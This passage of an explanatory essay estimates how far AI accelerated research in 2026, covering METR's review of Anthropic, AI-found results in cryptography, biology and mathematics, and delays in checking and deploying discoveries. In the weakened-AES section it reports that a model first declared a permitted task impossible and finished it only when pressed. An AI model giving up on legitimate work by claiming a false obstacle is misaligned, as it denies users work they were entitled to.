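People can sincerely report a large speedup when AI has added little value. Suppose someone spends half a day on a useful job that would have taken a full day without AI, and the other half on a dashboard that would have taken four days. She has done five days' work in one, so she might say she is five times as productive. But she could have finished the useful job that day without AI, so AI has added only the dashboard.

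Some of this extra work is useful. Anthropic reports that Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that reduced one kind of error a thousandfold. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. But Anthropic presents the fixes as work that wouldn't otherwise have happened, so they didn't save the company four years.

When METR asked about several dates, the median respondent estimated the gain in value at 1.3 times for March 2025 and 2 times for March 2026, and expected 2.5 times by March 2027. There are good reasons to think these figures are too high. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest answers of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. It could examine the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. Only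 about 2 per cent of the people it emailed took part, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

Respondents seemed to value AI highly. The median respondent told METR they would give up 29 per cent of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, partly because nobody had to pay and some people offered more than their whole estimated wage.

Anthropic's staff have reported larger gains. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams, and the median respondent reported producing about 4 times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower. If its staff overestimated their speed by the same factor as the developers in the 2025 trial, the true figure would be about 2.7, though there is no reason to expect the same error.

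In May, METR (2026) reviewed a staff survey that Anthropic had used in a report on the risks of its models. METR concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and how it framed them. In its own later survey, METR recommends asking managers how much value their teams produce, since they may judge this more objectively than the people doing the work.

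### METR's investigation of Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees. According to thezvi, the data it received included test scores for unreleased models, records of computing power and algorithmic efficiency, staff surveys, and spending on AI agents. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive.

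In conclusions published on 5 November, METR estimated a doubling relative to Anthropic's pace between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that most but not all of the METR staff on the project agreed with it.

The main public evidence is a 1.9-fold speed-up in benchmark scores (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8), which METR measured on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9.

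The result depends heavily on which models are included. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Haiku 5.5 had given a factor of 1.7. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, according to Infobae. The Indian Express reports that three of these finished training between July and October. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4.

METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may be too low, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. An error in the earlier scores wouldn't need to be very large to explain the drop. If Anthropic's earlier rate of progress was 36 per cent higher than measured, and its recent rate is correct, the 1.9 figure falls to 1.4.

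METR guesses that AI caused about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. If the 80 per cent is right, METR's range of 1.3 to 3 implies that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress about 1.2 to 2.4 times faster. AI still worked mainly as an assistant. It could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, but researchers told METR they saw "signs of life".

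The true acceleration could be smaller than METR thought, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. It could be larger if METR gave too little weight to the continuing automation of research. METR wasn't confident in its finding that no bottleneck would stop progress in the next 12 months, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

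Anthropic redacted estimates of algorithmic progress, details of forecasts, and the analysis of bottlenecks. Publishing this material might not have settled the matter, since METR found that much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, he argued that the causes of the speed-up are commercially sensitive and that revealing them could help others go faster. This concern is reasonable, but it means the public is likely to see less of the evidence for acceleration as that evidence gets stronger. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he agreed with many of METR's conclusions and promised that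 Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

METR took no payment from Anthropic but received free use of its models. One member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised the redactions. Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

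METR's access revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In its public risk report in August, the company described the speed-up from AI as significant but less than a doubling. Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

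The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure, but it mattered because Anthropic's safety policy used a doubling as a threshold. METR thought the public report understated the acceleration overall. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had in mid-July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

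### Why the figures disagree

Anthropic's staff reported a twelvefold gain in productivity with the company's best internal model, while METR found that Anthropic's progress had sped up twofold. The two figures measure different things, as do most of the other figures from 2026.

| Factor | What increased | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| 52 | Speed of a small training program | The original program |
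| 12 | Staff productivity, by their own estimate | Working without AI |
| 8 | Code merged per person per day | 2021–2024 |
| 2.5 | One researcher's output, in Kwa's model | Before coding agents |
| 2.3 | Efficiency with chip time in experiments | The best human expert |
| 1.9 | Growth in Anthropic's index scores | Before October 2025 |

Even an enormous speedup on one task can have little effect on a researcher's overall pace. If AI makes a task 52 times faster, but the task used to take a tenth of the researcher's time, their work as a whole goes only about 11 per cent faster. The remaining work then becomes the bottleneck. For example, Anthropic has found that people can't review code as quickly as Claude writes it, and that its staff have far more ideas than the company can pursue.

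A company's progress also speeds up less than its researchers' output, because research needs computing power as well as labour. With the exponent of 0.55, a true twelvefold gain for every researcher would make the company progress 3.9 times as fast. That is still above the top of METR's range, so the need for computing power explains only part of the difference.

The calculation also works in reverse. If AI makes Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster, its researchers should be about 2.7 times as productive as without AI, which is close to Kwa's 2.5. Even if progress had tripled in speed, with AI responsible for 80 per cent of that, researchers would be only about five times as productive. The exponent is a rough estimate, so the agreement with Kwa could be a coincidence. But these figures fit together much better if the staff reports are several times too high, which would be a larger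 error than the one in the 2025 trial.

Timing could explain some of the remaining difference. The twelvefold figure describes work with the newest model in October, while the 1.9 covers a year in which most of the work used weaker models. Training also takes months, so research that went faster in October may not improve test scores until 2027. If staff are even six times as productive, the same formula predicts that Anthropic will progress about 2.7 times as fast as it would without AI, and its scores should rise noticeably faster in 2027 than in 2026.

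## Results that AI reached in hours or days

Anthropic's progress as a whole may only have doubled in speed, but in 2026 AI models took hours or days to answer individual questions that had been open for years or decades. These cases show that a short gap is possible. But the published times usually cover only the search for an answer, not the work of choosing the question and checking the result.

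### Half an hour and sixty hours

The fastest case involved a historical puzzle. Much of the encryption on the web relies on elliptic curves that the US standards agency NIST adopted in 2000. The National Security Agency (NSA) had supplied the seeds, numbers that determine part of each curve's definition, but never explained where it got them. Some people suspected it had chosen them to hide a weakness.

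In October 2026 an Anthropic employee asked an internal Claude model, without hints, how the NSA had produced the seeds. The model found the answer in under half an hour, according to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026). It guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary random number generator of the 1990s, and wrote a program to compare 34 possible set-ups with the published numbers. Several seeds had zeros where a generator called lrand48 always leaves them, which had about a 1 in 5,800 chance of happening by luck. The model then ran the generator backwards and found that the NSA had started it from the computer's clock, on dates between May 1997 and April 1998.

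The puzzle was 25 years old, but people hadn't been working on it all that time. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda organised a bounty only in 2023. The usual theory was that an NSA employee had made the seeds from a joke phrase, so anyone who searched for the phrase was looking for something that didn't exist. The model dropped this theory at the start, which may have helped more than its speed.

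The answer was also very easy to check. news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that Anthropic published code that reproduces all 160 bits of the seeds it explains. The generator has only about four billion possible starting values, while a 160-bit number can take about 10⁴⁸, so an exact match is very unlikely to be a coincidence. One seed remains unexplained.

HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures that would resist quantum computers, was a more difficult case. It had survived two rounds of expert review over two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find and verify a better attack. The attack reduced the work needed to break the smallest version of HAWK by a factor of about 67 million, though the larger versions remain impractical to attack.

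One researcher, who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, supervised the work for a week, mostly giving advice on project management. Several copies of the model worked together, and one made the crucial idea work after another had rejected it as infeasible. Earlier research had also shown them what to look for. It had proved that a certain kind of symmetry would allow an attack, but had not settled whether HAWK had one that an attacker could find.

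In a second project, which cost about the same, Mythos Preview spent a week improving the best attack on a weakened version of AES, a widely used cipher. At first the model wrote that the task was impossible. In later prompts, the researcher included almost no cryptography but told the model to look for results worth publishing and not to switch to an easier target. The model worked out the mathematics by itself, but it would have produced no result if the researcher hadn't insisted that it continue.

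### Calendar time and total work

In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found an unusual system in the DNA of viruses that infect bacteria. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system that scientists adapted for editing genes. Anthropic's biologists had asked for interesting new reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents searched for 21 hours, picked out 3,500 of these enzymes and narrowed them to 20. One agent noticed a repeating stretch of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme.

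950 agents working for 21 hours is 19,950 agent-hours. A person who works 2,000 hours a year would need about ten years to put in as many hours. But this doesn't mean the agents did ten years of human work. Anthropic estimates that such an analysis can take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If it takes three months, the comparison looks like this:

| | Agents | One scientist | Difference |
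|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar time | 21 hours | About 2,200 hours | Agents about 100 times faster |
| Total work | 19,950 hours | About 500 hours | Agents used 40 times as many hours |

The agents took far less calendar time because so many of them worked at once. A single agent working the same total number of hours would have taken more than two years.

An agent-hour may also contain much less than an hour's work. Free Press Journal's *Anthropic's Claude Discovers New Enzyme System* reports that the agents used about 210 million tokens, which is only three tokens per second for each agent. A single model writing 50 tokens per second could produce that much text in seven weeks. The agents presumably spent most of the 21 hours waiting, perhaps for database searches.

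Using many agents works well when a task divides into separate pieces. The database held more than 200,000 sequences, or about 210 per agent, and each agent could examine its share without waiting for the others. A long proof in which each step depends on the previous one would benefit much less.

The discovery may not have been entirely new. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who had recently finished a doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that his unpublished research described "essentially the same finding". He had used Claude extensively for that research. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* reports that he had shared unpublished material with it and questioned whether Anthropic's discovery was independent. Anthropic said it had not trained the model on users' conversations, and there is no established evidence that it used his work. Anthropic also acknowledged that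 earlier research had identified the enzyme, and claimed only to have discovered the DNA pattern beside it.

If the agents found the pattern independently, their search took 21 hours, even if the Copenhagen team found it first. But that figure would be very weak evidence of how fast AI makes discoveries if information from Mestre's conversations had somehow reached the model. It also isn't fair to compare the 21 hours with the years Mestre's team had studied the system, because those years would have included much more than spotting the pattern.

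### Eleven days to rewrite Bun

Jarred Sumner wrote the first version of Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, by himself in a year. In May 2026 he used Claude to translate Bun from the programming language Zig to Rust. The translation took 11 days and cost $165,000, according to *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?* (Lockwood, 2026). Sumner disclosed in his own account (Bun, 2026) that he worked for Anthropic, which had bought Bun in December 2025.

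Sumner's year and Claude's 11 days were spent on different jobs. Sumner had to decide what Bun should do and how, while Claude had a finished program to copy and a set of tests to check whether each part worked. But the program had also grown a great deal since the first version. The translation involved nearly a million lines of code, according to Techzine's *Bun zet verrassende stap van Zig naar Rust*. The best comparison would be with a team translating the same program by hand, but no team has done that.

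Sumner merged the new code into the main version at the end of the 11 days, but users had to wait much longer for it. Lockwood found that by 27 July Bun had gone 11 weeks without a release, its longest break since at least 2022. The number of unmerged changes proposed by Bun's automated account had risen from 1,277 to 2,475 in 18 days, about 67 a day. This suggests that AI was writing changes much faster than the team could deal with them.

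Bun's developers reported that the existing tests passed on every supported system. Critics replied that the team had altered some tests so that the Rust version would pass, and that users were reporting errors the Zig version didn't have. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), the creator of Zig, criticised the quality of Bun's Zig code. He isn't neutral, since Bun had just abandoned his language, but if he is right, a faithful translation would have copied many of the old flaws.

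### From hours to weeks in mathematics

OpenAI's model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*. The elapsed time again understates the work, because thousands of agents took part, according to Free Press Journal. Even 2,000 agents working for the full 88 hours would have put in 176,000 agent-hours. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem, alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas. OpenAI denied this.

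On 6 October OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or partial solutions to 372 problems. The average result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

The three-hour figure applies to a successful attempt, and most attempts failed or produced nothing OpenAI considered worth publishing. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company gave the model about 4,000 problems. The 372 with published results are about 9 per cent of these. If the other attempts also took three hours each, the total was 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per published result. That is about ten times the advertised figure, though still remarkably little time for problems that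 specialists had failed to solve.

The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three of the 722 manuscripts because one contained a sign error and the other two depended on it, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*. The company also revised 14 others. The three withdrawals reflect only what it found within a day. About 42 per cent of the main results came with proofs that a computer could check. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected most of the rest to be correct or fixable, but thought that some would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

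The results also varied in importance. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 manuscripts close to his field, number theory, and only seven seemed relevant to him, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). One person's reading of 30 papers can't establish how many of the 372 were breakthroughs, but it suggests that far fewer than 372 were.

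One clearly important result in the release concerned matrix multiplication, a basic operation on grids of numbers that AI systems perform constantly. With the schoolbook method, doubling the width of the grids multiplies the work by 2³, or 8. Since 1969, researchers had gradually reduced the exponent from 3 to about 2.37. OpenAI's model reduced it to 9/4, or 2.25, so doubling the width of very large grids multiplies the work by about 4.8.

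On 24 November OpenAI published a proof that no method can do better. Kasanmascheff reports in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication* that the proof surprised the computer scientist Scott Aaronson more than the faster method had, because nobody had been able to prove that the exponent was above 2. The model had been working on the proof for seven weeks, since the October release, according to a post quoted in Gigazine's *OpenAIが57年来の数学の難問「行列乗算はどこまで効率化できるのか」に決着をつける論文を公開*.

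The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed, took about as long. Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, announced it on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math’s Most Famous Problem?* (2026) gives a timeline from 6 October to 16 November, just under six weeks. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* reports that some forecasters had expected the problem to remain unsolved until 2035, and that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested in October that people and AI might solve it by 2050.

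Alpöge had been preparing for this problem since he was a student. By his account, he steered the work towards the right setting, and Claude then supplied the step that he expects to astonish mathematicians. So it took six weeks for one of the best-prepared people in the world, working with an extremely capable model. Someone who knew less number theory might have needed much longer or failed, although the HAWK attack shows that the supervisor doesn't always have to be a specialist.

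### How long it takes to check a result

A discovery isn't much use until people know that it is correct, so checking can become the bottleneck once AI has shortened the search.

Mathematics has an unusually good solution to this problem, a programming language called Lean in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that a small program called the kernel does the checking, using basic rules of logic. Programmers have written several versions of the kernel in different languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. Alpöge's proof runs to about 17 million lines, far too many for a person to read. A day after he published it, the organisation that develops Lean had checked it and declared "full confidence" in it.

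Translating a proof into Lean can take longer than finding it. *Secret Unified Physics Slop* quotes OpenAI's dates for another Millennium Prize problem, on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. The model wrote a proof of the first half of the problem, that the theory exists in a strict mathematical sense, by 9 September. OpenAI finished the Lean version on 16 October, 37 days later.

| Result | Time to find | Time to check |
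|---|---|---|
| Navier–Stokes | 88 hours | 17 hours, including the translation into Lean |
| HAWK | About 60 hours, including checking | |
| Weakened AES | A week | Nearly a month |
| Riemann hypothesis | Just under six weeks | A day, once the Lean code was public |
| Yang–Mills, first half | Not published | 37 days to finish the Lean version |
| CRISPR-like system | 21 hours | Function still unknown in October |

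The attacks on HAWK and AES cost about the same to find, but the HAWK attack was much easier to check. Anyone can run it on a computer and see whether it recovers a key. The AES attack needs an impossible amount of data, so two researchers who weren't specialists had to learn the relevant cryptography and follow the argument, which took them several hundred hours. Experts would probably have been faster.

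Lean also can't check whether a proof answers the question people meant to ask. Someone has to compare the formal statement with the original problem, as a committee of five physicists did for Yang–Mills. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean code for Navier–Stokes didn't correspond to the written paper. Hansen thinks the code does solve the problem, and OpenAI suggested that its models may have found two different proofs.

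Understanding a proof takes even longer. Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* quotes Alex Kontorovich, chair of mathematics at Rutgers University, on whether he understood the Riemann proof: "Not yet." People can even miss a major result in a public paper. Fakti's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* explains that one intermediate step in the matrix multiplication proof concerns circuits that check a list for duplicates. Two outside researchers say the step proves that such a circuit must grow faster than the list, a kind of result that specialists had sought since the early 1970s. OpenAI hadn't announced this result, and it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed it.

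Software is also quick to check, but only in the cases its tests cover. Bun's tests could show within hours that the new version behaved like the old one in those cases. Errors outside them appeared only when people used the program.

Progress in biology is much slower because researchers have to test ideas on living things. After the 21-hour search, Anthropic's scientists confirmed in the laboratory that the repeated DNA produces short pieces of RNA. They still didn't know what the system does for the virus or whether it could edit genes. More agents could suggest more explanations, but each explanation would need its own experiments.

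### Why the cases don't give a rate

OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution on 8 September and the matrix multiplication proof on 24 November. Five other announcements came between those dates: the CRISPR-like system, the 722 manuscripts, the elliptic-curve seeds, a set of three results that included Yang–Mills, and the Riemann hypothesis. The seven announcements were 13 days apart on average.

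But the figure depends almost entirely on what one counts. Leaving out the seeds result, which concerned a historical question, and the CRISPR-like system, whose importance is unknown, raises the average to 19 days. Counting the October release as 372 results instead of one lowers it to about five hours.

Announcement dates are a poor guide to when discoveries were made. OpenAI's model produced the Yang–Mills proof one day after the company announced its Navier–Stokes result, but the public learned of the proof almost seven weeks later. OpenAI also published 372 results in one day because it had saved them up. A release like that may be partly a one-time event, because a new model that can solve a tenth of the open problems people give it can work through all of them in one batch. The next batch will need a better model or new problems.

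Companies also choose which cases to publicise. A company is unlikely to announce that a thousand agents searched a database for 21 hours and found nothing. OpenAI was more open than most, disclosing roughly how many problems it had tried. Sutherland argued that it should also publish the problems that the model failed to solve. Outsiders could then test later models on those problems and measure how quickly the number of failures falls.

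In May, an OpenAI model disproved a 1946 conjecture by Paul Erdős about points a unit distance apart. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result in eight attempts. This shows that the first success wasn't a fluke, but when a proof takes several attempts, the true search time includes the failed ones.

People chose most of the problems, and choosing problems is a large part of research. HAWK, the Riemann hypothesis and matrix multiplication already had precise statements and were widely agreed to be important. Several mathematicians suspected, however, that OpenAI's model had generated some of the more obscure questions in the October release. OpenAI didn't respond when *Scientific American* asked about this.

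The Yang–Mills proof builds on techniques that Tadeusz Balaban developed in the 1980s. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes the physicist Edward Witten, who believes that ten Balabans would have completed the proof by the 1990s. The short times therefore measure the last stage of a long project. This doesn't make the proof less of an achievement, since human researchers rely on earlier work too. Witten knows of no similar starting point for the second half of the problem and guesses that a solution is "pretty far off".

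In some cases, AI found an existing solution rather than a new one. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems from a list of Erdős's questions. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains that the model had found solutions already in the literature, and that "open" meant only that the person maintaining the list didn't know of a solution. A search that takes minutes and saves a mathematician months of work is very useful, but it isn't a breakthrough. Within a year, though, OpenAI's models were producing new proofs of far harder results.

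## Delays between a discovery and its use

A mathematical proof is ready to use once someone has checked it, but a new drug, material or machine first needs laboratory experiments, and often trials, official approval and a new factory. Most of these steps take months or years, so a discovery that AI makes in hours may still take a decade to change anything outside the laboratory.

### Amdahl's law

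The computer scientist Gene Amdahl worked out in 1967 how much a whole job gains when only part of it gets faster. Suppose a job takes time T, and AI makes a share p of it s times faster. The rest still takes (1 − p)T, and the faster part now takes pT ÷ s. Dividing the old total by the new one gives Amdahl's law:

speed-up factor = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p ÷ s)

If nine years of a ten-year development run 100 times faster, they take about 33 days. If nobody can shorten the remaining year, the whole development takes 1.09 years, which is about nine times faster than before. Speeding up the nine years a million times instead of 100 would make the whole development only about ten times faster. Keeping the 100-fold speedup and halving the remaining year would make it about 17 times faster.

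The law describes the delay within one project, not the gap between one finished project and the next. If a new ten-year project starts every day, then after ten years one finishes every day. Long delays make the first results late, but later ones can still arrive close together unless something limits how many projects can run at once.

Developing a new drug can take up to 15 years and cost $2.6 billion, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Yet IQVIA (2026), a health data company, counted 79 new active substances reaching patients worldwide in a year, or about one every four and a half days.

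### Laboratory work

AI has shortened the first part of drug development. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose both the biological target and the molecule for rentosertib, a drug for a disease that scars the lungs. *AI in drug discovery* (Singh, 2026) reports that Insilico went from the target to a preclinical candidate, a molecule worth preparing for human trials, in 18 months instead of the usual three to four years. BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that this stage took 12 to 18 months across 22 of Insilico's candidates, compared with a typical 2.5 to four years.

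These figures compare one company with an industry average, so some of the difference may come from good management or the choice of projects. Even at face value, saving two years out of 15 makes the whole development only 1.15 times faster. Eliminating the stage entirely would make it only about 1.3 times faster.

Automated laboratories could speed up the physical work. In 2023 Nathan Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab in Berkeley, where robots mixed and heated powders while software chose the recipes. They reported making 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The following year Josh Leeman and colleagues re-examined the results and concluded that none of the materials was new, because the software had misidentified most of them and the rest were already known. The robots made samples faster, but identifying the samples still required an expert, and the powders took just as long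 to heat.

A promising material needs further tests before it can be used. Techno-Science describes a hypothetical case in which AI proposes hundreds of materials for storing energy. Researchers would have to check how stable each one was and how it behaved in a battery, and engineers would have to find a way to make it cheaply in large quantities.

### Trials and approval

Human trials take longer than the laboratory stage that AI has shortened. AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026) gives the typical figures published by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA):

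| Trial phase | Main question | People | Length | Drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Is it safe, and at what dose? | 20 to 100 | Several months | 70% |
| II | Does it seem to work? | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | 33% |
| III | Does it beat the alternative? | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% |

There is no good evidence yet that AI has shortened any of these phases. IQVIA found that development times across the industry had recently grown to match their longest point of the past decade, but this is weak evidence about AI's effect because so few drugs that AI helped discover have reached the later phases.

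The disease often determines how long a trial takes. Rentosertib began its Phase III trial in September 2026, with plans to treat 320 patients for 52 weeks each at 47 sites in China, according to City News Service's *AI Drug Discovery Has Found Buyers. Now Comes the Hard Part* (2026). The trial mainly measures how much lung capacity patients lose, and the disease progresses slowly enough that a clear difference takes months to appear. The trial should end in late 2029, more than three years after it began. Recruiting patients probably accounts for much of the extra time. If all 320 started on the same day, the trial could finish in little more than a year, but more computing could not shorten the 52 weeks of treatment.

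Psoriasis, a skin disease, responds to treatment quickly enough that Takeda measured the main results for its pill zasocitinib after 16 weeks. The company still followed patients for up to a year and needed nearly 3,000 across its trials. The FDA is giving the pill a priority review and should decide in the first quarter of 2027, roughly half a year after accepting the application.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill, could become the first approved drug designed with AI, as none had full FDA approval by October 2026. But people disagree about what counts as designed with AI. AIAIAI.FYI notes that Nimbus, which discovered the pill, combined machine learning with simulations based on physics. In a trial against a rival drug, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of over 35 per cent of patients, more than 2.5 times the rival's rate, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’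 Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*.

AI could also bring approvals closer together by reducing the number of failures. A 2024 analysis found that 80 to 90 per cent of AI-discovered molecules passed Phase I, well above the industry average. IQVIA's more recent figure is 75 per cent for small companies' AI-enabled programmes. However, Phase I mainly tests safety, and the results in Phase II are less clear. The 2024 analysis found a 40 per cent success rate in Phase II, which City News Service describes as no better than usual. BioSpace compares it with an industry average of 29 per cent, but warns that AI-focused companies had completed only ten trials. If 40 per cent means four successes out of ten, ordinary drugs with a 29 per cent success rate would do at least that well by luck about a third of the time.

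PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* gives a newer Phase II figure of 45 per cent, also from limited data. If that rate held up and nothing else changed, the same number of candidates would yield 55 per cent more approved drugs. The average gap between approvals would shrink by about a third, but each drug would still take as long to reach patients.

### Can AI shorten the slow steps?

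Amdahl's law assumes that the slow step stays as it is. People who expect much faster progress reply that AI could replace trials with simulations, run more trials at once or redesign them.

Simulation has had some early success. KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials* reports that some simulated trials take a month or less. One start-up, BioinvestGPT, gave Reuters its predictions for several important trials in advance, and five of the first six were right. This is encouraging, but guessing by coin toss would get at least five out of six right 11 per cent of the time. The wrong prediction was also an expensive kind of mistake, since the company predicted success for a heart drug that turned out not to reduce heart attacks or strokes.

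For now, drugmakers use these simulations to decide which trials to run, not to replace trials. Only about 12 per cent of drug candidates win approval, so avoiding hopeless trials would save a lot of money and free patients for better ones. Replacing trials would require a reliable simulation of the human body. Michael Levitt, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, said in Shanghai this year that there are good models of atoms and proteins but "we don't have good computer models for patients", according to City News Service.

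Running more trials at once would shorten the gaps between new drugs, but it would require many more volunteers. Starting one programme the size of zasocitinib's every day would take about 1.1 million new volunteers a year. The industry already spends about $140 billion a year on human trials.

Companies could also start Phase III before Phase II ends. That would shorten the delay for a drug that works, but if only 29 per cent of drugs pass Phase II, about 71 per cent of the early Phase III trials would be wasted. The strategy becomes cheaper as AI gets better at choosing drugs that work, so a higher success rate could indirectly make development faster.

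Regulators have started to change some of the steps. In December 2025 the FDA approved an AI tool that helps pathologists score liver biopsies in trials, according to Singh. In autumn 2026 US health officials announced measures to speed up trials, which KSL reports could eventually allow the use of predictive AI. These changes may matter more than faster drug design because they affect the part of the process that now takes longest.

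### Robots that build robots

A product that passes its tests may still need a factory, which typically takes one to two years to build, according to Forethought. Very ambitious projects have taken less than a year. *The Industrial Explosion* examines what would happen if robots could build factories and more robots.

Forethought expects the process to begin with AI helping people do manual work. AI would watch workers through cameras and microphones, advise them and reorganise their factories. Workers might become about twice as productive, better management might triple output, and the number of manual workers might double once AI had taken over office jobs. Together these changes would produce a one-time, roughly tenfold increase in physical output.

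In the second stage, robots would replace the manual workers. A network of factories would make the parts, the machines that make the parts, and so on, until the network could reproduce itself without human labour and without any single robot having to copy itself. Growth could then continue as long as there was enough energy and material. A third stage would use extremely small machines, because small things can generally reproduce faster than large ones.

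Forethought estimates in two ways how quickly the robots could first double in number:

- American manufacturers produce goods each year worth a little under half of their physical capital, after subtracting the cost of materials. If all of this went into new capital, the capital would double in about two years. Better management by AI might shorten that to a year or less.
- A robot that costs $100,000 and does the work of six people earning $40,000 each would pay for itself in five months. But doubling that fast would require new factories within weeks, so a more realistic figure is one to two years. Savings on human planners and engineers might bring it down to about a year.

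Both estimates are rough. The first ignores the cost of human labour and assumes that factories stop making cars and washing machines. The second starts from robots that can do every physical task as well as a person, but today's robots fail at most household chores. Forethought estimates about a year in the main text but "a few years" in an appendix. The most recent doubling of the world's stock of robots took six years.

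The doublings would speed up if robots became cheaper to make. Forethought expects the number of robots to double between one and five times before their cost halves, based on the experience of other industries. For the economy as a whole the figure is about three. When the cost halves, the same resources produce twice as many robots, so the growth rate doubles. If the first doubling takes a year, these assumptions give:

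| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Each gap, compared with the last | Doublings before the gap is under a week | Increase in robots by then | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 times | 6 | 64-fold | 2 years |
| 3 | 0.79 times | 18 | 260,000-fold | 4.8 years |
| 5 | 0.87 times | 29 | 540 million-fold | 7.6 years |

If the first doubling took three years instead, the middle row would take more than 14.

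Energy wouldn't stop this growth very soon. Forethought calculates that 5 per cent of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power about 100 trillion humanoid robots, a billion times as many as people have built so far. It also points out that animals with brains can multiply quickly, with fruit flies able to double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. Engineers may not be able to make factories do the same. As with Yudkowsky's series, any construction time that nobody could shorten would set a minimum gap.

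Forethought expects this loop to start later than the one in which AI improves software, because physical tasks are more varied and there is less data on how people do them. It should also run more slowly. Robot technology improves less quickly than AI algorithms, and building millions of robots would take a company years even with a perfect design, whereas it can run millions of copies of an AI model almost as soon as the model is trained. However, the robots could eventually speed up the software loop by building power stations and chip factories, which would relieve the shortage of computing power for AI research.

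### Adoption

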